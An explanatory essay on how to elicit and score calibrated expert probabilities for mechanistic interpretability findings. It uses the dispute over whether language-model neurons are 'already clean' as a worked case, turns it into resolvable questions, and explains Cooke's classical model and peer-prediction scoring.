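# Eliciting calibrated expert probabilities for interpretability findings

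## What is an interpretability finding, and what does a probability for one mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. An interpretability finding is a published claim about how such a network represents information or computes its answer. Researchers in the field often disagree about which findings are true. Risk analysts developed structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities, to deal with the same problem in assessing reactors and volcanoes. Applied to interpretability, the procedure would give each finding a probability, such as a 70% chance that it is true. But "true" can mean at least four things here, and an expert could reasonably give each a different probability.

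### Looking inside a network

Engineers train a language model by feeding text through a network and adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between its neurons, until the outputs are right. They don't write the rules it follows by hand. Neurons are small arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, and each produces a number, called its activation, for every input. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers have complete knowledge of the system at the lowest level and still cannot explain its behaviour.

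Researchers usually interpret a network by decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and then validating the description, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Neurons turn out to be poor parts, although they look like the natural ones. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a plain-language survey of the field, neurons 1 and 2 active together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread, so no single neuron has a meaning of its own. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to one recognisable thing.

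The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to convert the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then to rebuild the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each non-zero entry corresponds to one concept. Sparse autoencoders caused great excitement in 2023. Within two years, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were getting different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to almost any awe-struck text.

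A circuit is a larger unit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that a researcher hypothesises carries out a particular behaviour.

Two kinds of experiment test such hypotheses. In an ablation, the researcher switches a component off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and checks whether the behaviour gets worse. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it, then reruns the corrupted version with one component's activation copied from the clean run. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", and the corrupted version might change the names so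 that the model no longer favours "Mary". If copying the activation raises the score for "Mary" from 1 to 4, the component's patching score is 3. Researchers usually take a high patching score as evidence that the component contributes to the behaviour.

One example of an interpretability finding is that Claude, Anthropic's language model, takes two steps to name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, first identifying France and then the euro. The word "France" occurs in neither the question nor Claude's answer, "the euro". But Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern for "France" active partway through the network, and that when they replaced it with the pattern for "China", the answer changed to fit China.

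### Four claims inside one finding

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks it is wiser to proceed "claim by claim" than to dismiss whole areas. That is good advice, but even a finding as small as the one about France contains several claims.

The least demanding of them is that the result reproduces, meaning that someone who runs the same code on the same model with the same prompts gets the same numbers. Interpretability ought to do better on this than any laboratory science, because a network is a deterministic function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe experiments on it as perfectly reproducible. But some models are closed, so outsiders cannot rerun the France experiment on Claude itself, and software breaks. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a published library for finding circuits on that library's own standard task, and one of its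 seven documented search methods crashed every time.

A result can reproduce perfectly and still depend on choices that another competent researcher would have made differently. Mahale measured how much such choices matter for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to ablate, how to measure success and how large a circuit to keep, and took every option from published code. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 yielded a circuit. Two of these circuits, picked at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

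Some of those differences concern only the circuit's size. But the settings also gave contradictory locations, with 47.9% pointing to the early layers and 43.6% to the late ones. When Mahale compared the locations of equal-sized circuits, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, against 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits do carry information. The study covers only one small model and one task. Still, an expert who reads that a behaviour sits in the early layers, without knowing how the team chose its settings, has little reason to be 90% sure that a second team would agree.

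Whether a finding generalises to other models is a separate question. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* states the general idea, called universality, as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Chris Olah's team at OpenAI put it forward in 2020 as speculation. Astral Codex Ten reports that strategies that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, which is some reason for caution, although it concerns methods more than findings. Google's Gemini may also represent France as an intermediate step before it answers "euro", but experiments on Claude alone can't establish whether it does.

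The hardest claim is that the explanation is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's own. Two pupils can get the same sum right by different methods, so a correct description of one pupil's method would be wrong for the other. In the France case, the swap to China shows that the pattern can change the answer, but not whether Claude normally needs the pattern. There might also be a direct link from "Eiffel Tower" to "euro" that usually produces the answer and that the inserted pattern overrides.

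Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that patching in general can establish that a component is sufficient to shift the output, but not that it is necessary or the only one. Evidence from probes is weaker still. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, for instance to predict whether a model will refuse a request. If it succeeds, those activations contain information about refusal, but the network may not use it.

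A deeper worry is that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects examples from probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, all applied to networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out regions of its brain that seemed to respond. Even in trained networks, several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about one mechanism; a third later found both partly right.

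Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can get right or wrong, whereas *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as models that serve a purpose well or badly. On the second view, a probability that an explanation "is correct" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the purpose and the test. There is also no standard test. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

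An expert asked about the France finding might therefore give a 97% probability that it reproduces, 80% that it survives other analysis choices, 60% that it generalises and 35% that the explanation is correct. These figures are invented, but an expert could hold all four without contradiction. They don't have to fall in that order, since an explanation could be right for Claude and wrong for every other model.

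The way researchers write makes these claims easy to confuse. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what the method behind each claim could establish. About half had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports (53.5%, or 47% under a more lenient coding). A typical case is a paper that reports a patching result as "the" circuit. Language models did the coding, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The coders' disagreement may matter more for elicitation. Seven language models using the same codebook all agreed on how strong the wording was for only 34.4% of the claims. Human experts may well agree more often, but if two of them give 80% and 30% for the same sentence from an abstract, they may be judging different claims rather than disagreeing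 about the network.

### What 80% means

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim being true. Analysts ask for a number because people mean very different things by words like "likely". A credence of 80% can be read as a bet in which the expert should be roughly willing to stake four pounds to win one. Because the claim is either true or false, a single outcome can't show that 80% was the wrong number, and showing that takes outcomes from a series of claims.

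Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated expert gives 80% to each of ten claims, about eight should hold. If only four do, the expert was probably overconfident. But ten claims are too few to reliably tell a calibrated expert from an overconfident one. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated expert will see exactly eight hold only about 30% of the time, and an overconfident expert whose "80%" claims hold 60% of the time will still see eight or more hold about one time in six.

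Calibration alone is also not enough. If fifty of a hundred claims are true, an expert who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which claims are true. Another expert gives 90% to fifty of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 10% to the rest, of which five are true. This expert is just as well calibrated and has also separated most of the true claims from the false ones.

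The second expert's answers score higher on informativeness, which measures how concentrated an expert's probability distributions are. For a quantity, such as how much of a behaviour a certain circuit accounts for, one expert might answer "between 40% and 60%" and another "between 5% and 95%", each with the same confidence. The narrower range is more informative, provided that the true value falls inside such ranges as often as the expert claims.

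### Where formal elicitation comes from

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, had to estimate the probabilities of accidents with hardly any record. Its team documented every step it took to obtain expert estimates, so that other scientists could review them. Reviewers could then see how widely the experts differed, but it was still unclear whose estimates to trust.

From the late 1980s onwards, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, developed a method for testing experts, called the classical model. Experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. The analyst scores their replies on calibration and informativeness, then gives the experts who score well more weight on the target questions, whose answers nobody knows yet.

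The method spread from nuclear safety to other fields where people had to make decisions before data were available. Scientists on Montserrat have used it for years to judge the hazards of the island's volcano. Glaciologists have used it to forecast how far melting ice sheets will raise sea level. The World Health Organization has used it to estimate what share of the illness caused by certain hazards comes through food.

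Researchers can rerun an experiment on a network, unlike an eruption, so they don't always need to poll experts. To find out whether a result reproduces, rerunning the code is better than asking for opinions, at least where the model is open. The main obstacle to checking a finding against other analysis choices is the computation required, since Mahale needed thousands of runs for one behaviour in one small model. Experts' credences could add most on whether a finding is correct, because no agreed experiment would settle that, but this also makes those credences the hardest to score.

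No published study appears to have scored interpretability researchers on seed questions and used the scores to weight their credences about findings. The nearest work tests models rather than human experts' judgement about published findings. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models that answer exam questions; the panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies the calibration of an interpretability tool, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For now, the case for calibrated probabilities in interpretability therefore has to rely on evidence from other fields.

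## How can a disputed claim be turned into a question with a checkable answer?

Two experts who give 80% and 30% for the same claim may only be reading it differently, in which case nobody can score either number. The remedy is to reword the claim until both agree on an observation that would prove it wrong. A dispute from October 2026 is good to practise on because the disputed claim already included a number, yet experts still argued about different things.

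### The "Already Clean" dispute

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A famous example in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, interpreting neurons one at a time is mostly futile, which is a large part of why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

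On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped make the case for superposition while at OpenAI. The essay attributes much of the apparent tangle to InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools. After some ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas researchers had once found almost none.

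The main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that "roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole that can have its own job. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, but the two studies also used different standards, so the figures don't show how much the networks themselves have changed.

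The objections came within days. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, paraphrases three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had earlier advised colleagues to judge interpretability claim by claim, thought the essay was little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

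As reported, none of these objections contradicts the 90%. Cammarata could be right about the poles and Hilton right about the 0.01%, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how a million of them produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. So if an organiser asked all four for their probability that "neural networks are already clean", their answers would differ mostly because they mean different things by "clean".

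### What the 90% depends on

In a long note on the figure, Cammarata warns that it depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. One neuron fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on stories of other voyages or on steam engines. A rater who sees only the strong activations will assign it one function, while a rater who sees them all may assign it three. Cammarata examined some smaller sets of neurons more closely and, counting only strong activations, found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata cut the overall figure from a draft of the essay but restored it because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

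The unit also matters, because a headline that changes "neuron poles" to "neurons" changes the claim. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9). Even those neurons may have two jobs in all, one for each sign.

A neuron can also be judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two jobs if judged by the text that activates it, but only one if judged by its output. Using the output standard, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker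 support for Cammarata than it may seem, because it is a share of cases rather than of poles. A neuron that contributed one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not be counted among these cases.

Goodfire's follow-up used a different model and measure. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to the circuits they take part in. They report that the majority of neurons have either a single mode or one whose effects overwhelmingly outweigh those of the rest, but concede that some neurons are polysemantic. A majority could be 55% or 95%, so this result can't settle a bet made in October on "about 90%".

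### Four questions in place of one

A usable question must specify the model, the neurons, the activations, the raters, the deadline and who announces the answer. All four versions below use Qwen3-32B with the weights Alibaba published. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, too many to rate by hand, so the organiser draws 400 poles at random from those that fire on enough passages in a named public text collection, and publishes the list before any rating starts. Three researchers from outside Goodfire rate all 400 by 30 June 2027, and at least two of them must agree.

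The version nearest to Cammarata's claim concerns strong activations:

> For each of the 400 poles, the raters read 40 passages drawn at random from those where its activation exceeds half its maximum. Will they assign at least 36 of the 40 passages to a single job for at least 340 of the poles?

The bar is 340 of the 400 poles, or 85%, because a bar at exactly 90% would give the claim only about an even chance of passing if Cammarata were right. If the true share is 90%, the sample has well under a 1% chance of falling short of 340, and if the true share is 80%, it has about a 1% chance of reaching 340. With a sample of 100 poles and the same 85% bar, a correct claim would fail about 4% of the time by chance.

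Rater mistakes distort the result more than random sampling does. Suppose the true share is 90% and a single rater judges 90% of poles correctly, whether or not the pole really has one job. That rater will report one job for only 82% of poles, and the claim will fail although it is true. If three such raters make mistakes independently and the majority decides, the reported share rises to about 88% and the claim passes. At five minutes a pole, each rater would need about 33 hours.

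The wording also needs to include "above half its maximum", because the obvious alternative, a rule of the top 3%, selects different text. For example, if a hypothetical pole fires on 10,000 passages with a maximum activation of 20, but goes above 10 on only 50 of them, the half-maximum rule selects those 50, while the top 3% rule selects 300, most of them much weaker. Cammarata doubts that any one standard suits every neuron, which may well be true, but a question has to specify one. The raters should also see some text after the point where the neuron fires. An automated tool attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron when often it was only detecting that the word "boat" came next, and the tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

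This version says nothing about weak activations, so a second one covers them:

> The raters read 40 passages for each of 400 poles, ten from each of four equal bands between 10% and 100% of the pole's maximum activation. Will they assign at least 36 of the 40 passages to a single job for at least 340 of the poles?

Anyone who accepts Cammarata's note should give this a lower probability. How much lower depends on what the raters count as one job. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump whose weak activations include MAGA hats, and reasonable people will differ over whether that is one job or two related ones. The organiser should settle a dozen such cases in the instructions and show them to the experts before they answer. The choices may be arbitrary as long as everyone knows them. But a "no" might matter little for how the model behaves. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest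 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, their model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 2.9%.

Both questions would probably count the "John" neuron as a failure. A third asks about output:

> The organiser switches off each pole in 40 passages where it fires strongly and lists, for each pole, the 20 words that lose the most probability. Will the raters say that the 20 words belong to one concept for at least 340 of the 400 poles?

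This version is weak for early neurons, which mostly feed later ones and may hardly change the next word, so their lists could be noise. It also ignores why a neuron fires, which is most of what interests someone who wants to know when a neuron for deception would fire.

People are good at finding themes in lists, so all three questions need fake poles mixed in with the real ones. For the passage questions, the organiser can build 50 fakes, each combining ten passages from each of four different poles, and cancel the question if the raters find a single job in more than five of the fakes. A stricter control, in the spirit of the dead-salmon paper, would use poles from an untrained copy of the network. If raters found "one job" in those nearly as often as in real poles, a "yes" would be weak evidence about what Qwen3-32B had learned.

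None of this would move Potts or Nanda much, since they doubt that the result changes the larger problem. A question about use comes closer to their objection:

> By 31 December 2027, will a monitor built only from Qwen3-32B's neurons and their written descriptions catch more jailbreak attempts than a probe trained on the same model's activations, when each raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts?

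A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. The organiser would have to name the two teams and keep the test prompts secret until both monitors were finished. The answer would be useful to anyone who runs a model, but it would be poor evidence about Cammarata's original claim. A probe might win even if every neuron description were right, and the neuron monitor might lose because its builders had too little time.

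Hilton's 0.01% remains out of reach of all four. To test it, somebody would first have to say what it is a percentage of.

### Who rates and who decides

Experts with a stake in the answer shouldn't rate the poles. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. That gives Goodfire's staff, however honest they are, a financial reason to hope for a high figure, while researchers who have spent years on sparse autoencoders have a professional reason to hope for a low one.

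The 90% claim may soon be tested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai, announced a labelling study of it. The post's title already gives an answer, so the study will persuade more people if Goodfire agrees to the threshold and the instructions before anyone labels a neuron. The study is also a rare opportunity for elicitation. If a panel of experts gave their probabilities before the results came out, those probabilities could be scored within months.

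The raters could be members of the public instead of researchers. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used psychophysics, the experimental study of how people perceive stimuli, to compare neurons with features from sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Language models would be much cheaper and could rate all 1.6 million neurons. But they often disagree with each other, as Joshi and colleagues' coders did, so a question that relies on one has to specify the exact version and include the prompt.

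### Why the wording must fix the analysis

Two competent analysts can get different answers from the same network, as happened after the essay appeared. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised blocks called experts. Another block, the shared expert, processes every token. For each token, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. When it ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The answer to "Does this model need fewer than 10% of its active neurons?" therefore depends on whether the shared expert is counted, a detail that few readers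 of an abstract would notice.

The direction of a trend can also depend on the measure. inneratom-ai tested how many neurons per token each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, must keep if its loss may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who bet that "larger models are cleaner" would win if the bet were settled by the share, but lose if it were settled by the count. The count seems more useful to anyone who has to read the neurons, because it measures how many there are to read.

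The result also depends on which text the analyst uses. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire tested, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues more broadly that an explanation proves its value on unfamiliar text, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that has one function on Wikipedia text might have several on these inputs.

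The comparison text matters just as much when the test is prediction. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, a judge model given a description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text. The description "fires on ships" is enough to tell a passage about the Titanic from a recipe, but not to tell a neuron that fires on the Titanic from one that fires on ferries. A question that used such close comparisons would be much harder to pass. In a more demanding test from the same study, a model used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

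The problem is worse for circuits. The defensible settings in Mahale's study split almost evenly between placing a behaviour in the early layers and placing it in the late ones. Suppose an organiser asks "Does this behaviour arise in the early layers?" and leaves the settings to whoever runs the test. A well-informed expert should answer about 48%, the share of defensible settings that place it there. The expert's uncertainty is then about which settings the tester will pick, not about the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested EAP-IG, a widely used method for finding circuits, by varying the prompts, the wording, the settings and the amount of added noise. They found that the circuits it returned also varied a good deal in structure, and they recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

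The organiser can fix every setting, which makes the answer definite but narrow, and an expert with enough computing power could run the test instead of making a judgement. Or the organiser can ask how much the result varies across settings: "If we draw 100 combinations at random from this published list of settings, how many will locate the behaviour in the early layers?" For most interpretability findings the second approach is better, because readers of a paper want to know whether a result would hold if another team chose the settings. It takes more work, and somebody still has to decide which settings belong on the list.

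Even with the settings fixed, a question can't be resolved if its possible answers don't cover what turns out to be true. Lan and colleagues describe a case where two contradictory accounts of a mechanism both proved partly right. An organiser who had asked "Which of the two is correct?" could not have resolved the question. It would have been better to ask about each component separately, for example whether switching it off lowers accuracy on a named task by at least 20 percentage points. The results could then support parts of both accounts.

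### The bets people have already made

Forecasting sites have tried interpretability questions without using any of these methods. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a market on the question "Is superposition true?" that resolves by poll. A price of 70% in that market would be hard to interpret because the question can be read in more than one way. Researchers have built toy networks in which superposition certainly occurs, so on one reading the answer is already yes. On another, the question is whether superposition explains most of what goes on inside large language models, which no experiment has settled.

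Even specialists confuse superposition with the polysemanticity they observe in neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Nanda's glossary for the difference: superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but the converse doesn't hold. A network with no more features than neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if its features don't line up with single neurons. If Cammarata is right that nearly all neurons have a single function, that counts against superposition. But if most neurons are polysemantic, superposition is only one possible explanation, so the two claims need separate markets.

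Another problem with the poll is that traders make money by predicting the voters rather than the network. A trader who was sure that the superposition hypothesis is wrong, but expected most voters to believe it, should buy "yes". The resulting price could be a decent forecast of opinion, but it would measure the truth only if the voters knew the answer by the time of the poll.

Another market, on how much of GPT-2 researchers understand, has the same problem as Hilton's 0.01%, because understanding can be measured in several ways. The 1.7% in OpenAI's 2023 project was a share of neurons in a version of GPT-2. Somebody else might measure the share of behaviours with a known circuit, or how much of the model's accuracy survives when researchers replace its parts with their descriptions. These measures could easily differ by a factor of ten or more. A trader who knows a lot about GPT-2 therefore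 has no advantage over one who is good at guessing how the market's creator will decide.

Metaculus, another forecasting site, chose a better subject when it asked about downstream uses of sparse autoencoders, meaning practical tasks outside interpretability itself. Outsiders can check whether such a use has occurred. But an engineer can use a sparse autoencoder to detect harmful prompts, and that counts as a use even if a simple probe does the job better at a hundredth of the cost. The question must therefore specify a rival method and how much better the sparse autoencoder has to perform, or optimists and pessimists can both claim to have been right.

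### When nobody can check the answer

These methods don't work for some claims. Whether Claude "really" uses France as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "euro" may be one of them, because researchers don't agree on what would settle it. An organiser can instead ask about an observable event, such as whether a peer-reviewed paper will dispute the explanation by the end of 2028. But researchers tend to write papers about findings that attract attention, so a wrong explanation that nobody checks will go undisputed. Alternatively, a panel of five named judges can rule on the evidence against a written standard. Their ruling is still a poll of opinion, but it is better than an open vote because the judges have read the evidence.

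Peer prediction takes a different route and scores people against each other. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts what percentage of the other experts will give each answer. An answer then earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln (share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

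Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of a panel say the France explanation is correct, and the average prediction was 20%. A "yes" answer scores ln (0.30 ÷ 0.20), about +0.41, and a "no" answer scores ln (0.70 ÷ 0.80), about −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because more people chose it than the panel predicted. Experts also get a second score for their predictions, which is highest when the predicted percentages match the actual ones.

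The argument that this makes people honest relies on them treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose experts who believe the explanation expect 40% of the panel to agree with them, while experts who doubt it expect only 20% to believe it. A believer then expects "yes" to be surprisingly common, because the doubters' lower guesses will pull the average prediction for "yes" below 40%. A doubter expects 80% to say "no", and thinks "no" will be surprisingly common because the believers' guesses will pull the average prediction for "no" below 80%. Each therefore expects a higher score for answering honestly.

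Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members would all draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Interpretability is a small field with rival schools, and in a panel of 12, one changed answer moves the share of people giving that answer by about eight percentage points. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) presents a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people. But it also assumes that they start with shared beliefs, which Goodfire's researchers and their critics probably don't have.

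A more serious problem is that the score rewards honesty, and most of a panel can be honest but wrong. If an unnoticed flaw in a standard patching method leads 90% of a panel to believe a false explanation, and the panel predicted that 80% would believe it, the believers score ln (0.90 ÷ 0.80), or about +0.12. The doubters, who are right, score ln (0.10 ÷ 0.20), or about −0.69. An analyst who used those scores as weights would give the most influence to the people who were wrong.

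The method can also find the right answer when only a minority knows it, provided those people know that others don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicts, so choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer gives the right one. In interpretability, the equivalent would be a few researchers who had tried a method on random networks and seen it succeed. If nobody has run that test, the scores can't reveal what it would show.

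Seed questions with known answers are a safer basis for weighting experts than peer prediction, because a shared mistake on a seed question lowers the score of everyone who makes it. It is still worth asking experts to predict their colleagues' answers, since this takes a minute. If 30% of a panel doubt an explanation and the panel had expected 5%, someone should ask the doubters what they have seen.

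## How does the classical model score and weight experts?

Cooke's classical model scores each expert's answers to the seed questions for calibration and informativeness, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. The standard form requires questions with numerical answers, so using it for yes/no claims about networks requires some adaptation.

### Three numbers and four bins

For each question, the expert gives three numbers. Suppose the question is what percentage of a model's accuracy on a task disappears when a researcher switches off one component. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 believes there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 30%, an even chance that it is below 50%, and a 95% chance that it is below 70%. These numbers are the expert's 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles. Ranges like 30 to 70 should contain the true value nine times in ten.

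The quantiles divide the scale into four bins: below 30, 30 to 50, 50 to 70, and above 70. The four bins have the same probabilities, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), on every question, so the analyst can add up the results from questions on different subjects, such as neurons and circuits. Over ten seed questions, a calibrated expert should have on average 0.5 true values in each outer bin and 4.5 in each inner bin.

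### The calibration score

The analyst counts how many true values fell in each bin and divides by the number of seeds, N, to get the observed shares s. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the gap between s and p with a quantity called relative information:

I(s;p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to the total, which is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they move apart. The test statistic is 2N·I(s;p). If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are numerous and independent, it roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how far counts in four bins stray from their expected values by chance. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the independence assumption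 often fails.

The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a statistic at least as large as the expert's:

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s;p))

Statisticians call this a p-value and normally use it to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, but Cooke uses it to score experts. A score near zero means that a calibrated expert would almost never do this badly.

Take two invented experts who have each answered ten seeds about interpretability. Expert A's counts in the four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1:

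20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83

Expert B is overconfident. Seven of the ten true values lie outside B's ranges, and the counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3:

20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) = 21.1, which gives a score of 0.0001

No expert can beat 0.83 with ten seeds, as Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out, because a bin can't contain half a true value. The score is highest with two misses and drops steeply after that:

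| True values outside the range | Counts in the four bins | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |
| 7 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values can still score badly. If their medians are always too high, their counts are 0, 10, 0 and 0 and they score about 0.001.

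Small differences between scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten seed questions, except that one got four medians exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. The method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower bin, so the exact answers made the counts lopsided. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

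Even that threshold catches only gross overconfidence. With ten independent seeds, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, with misses equally likely on either side, still scores above 0.05 about seven times in ten. A perfectly calibrated expert scores below 0.05 about 3% of the time. Cooke accepts ten seeds as a compromise, because more would tire the experts and because the differences within real panels are usually large. Among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, Hanea and Nane found that 73% scored below 0.05, so B is a realistic example.

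### The information score

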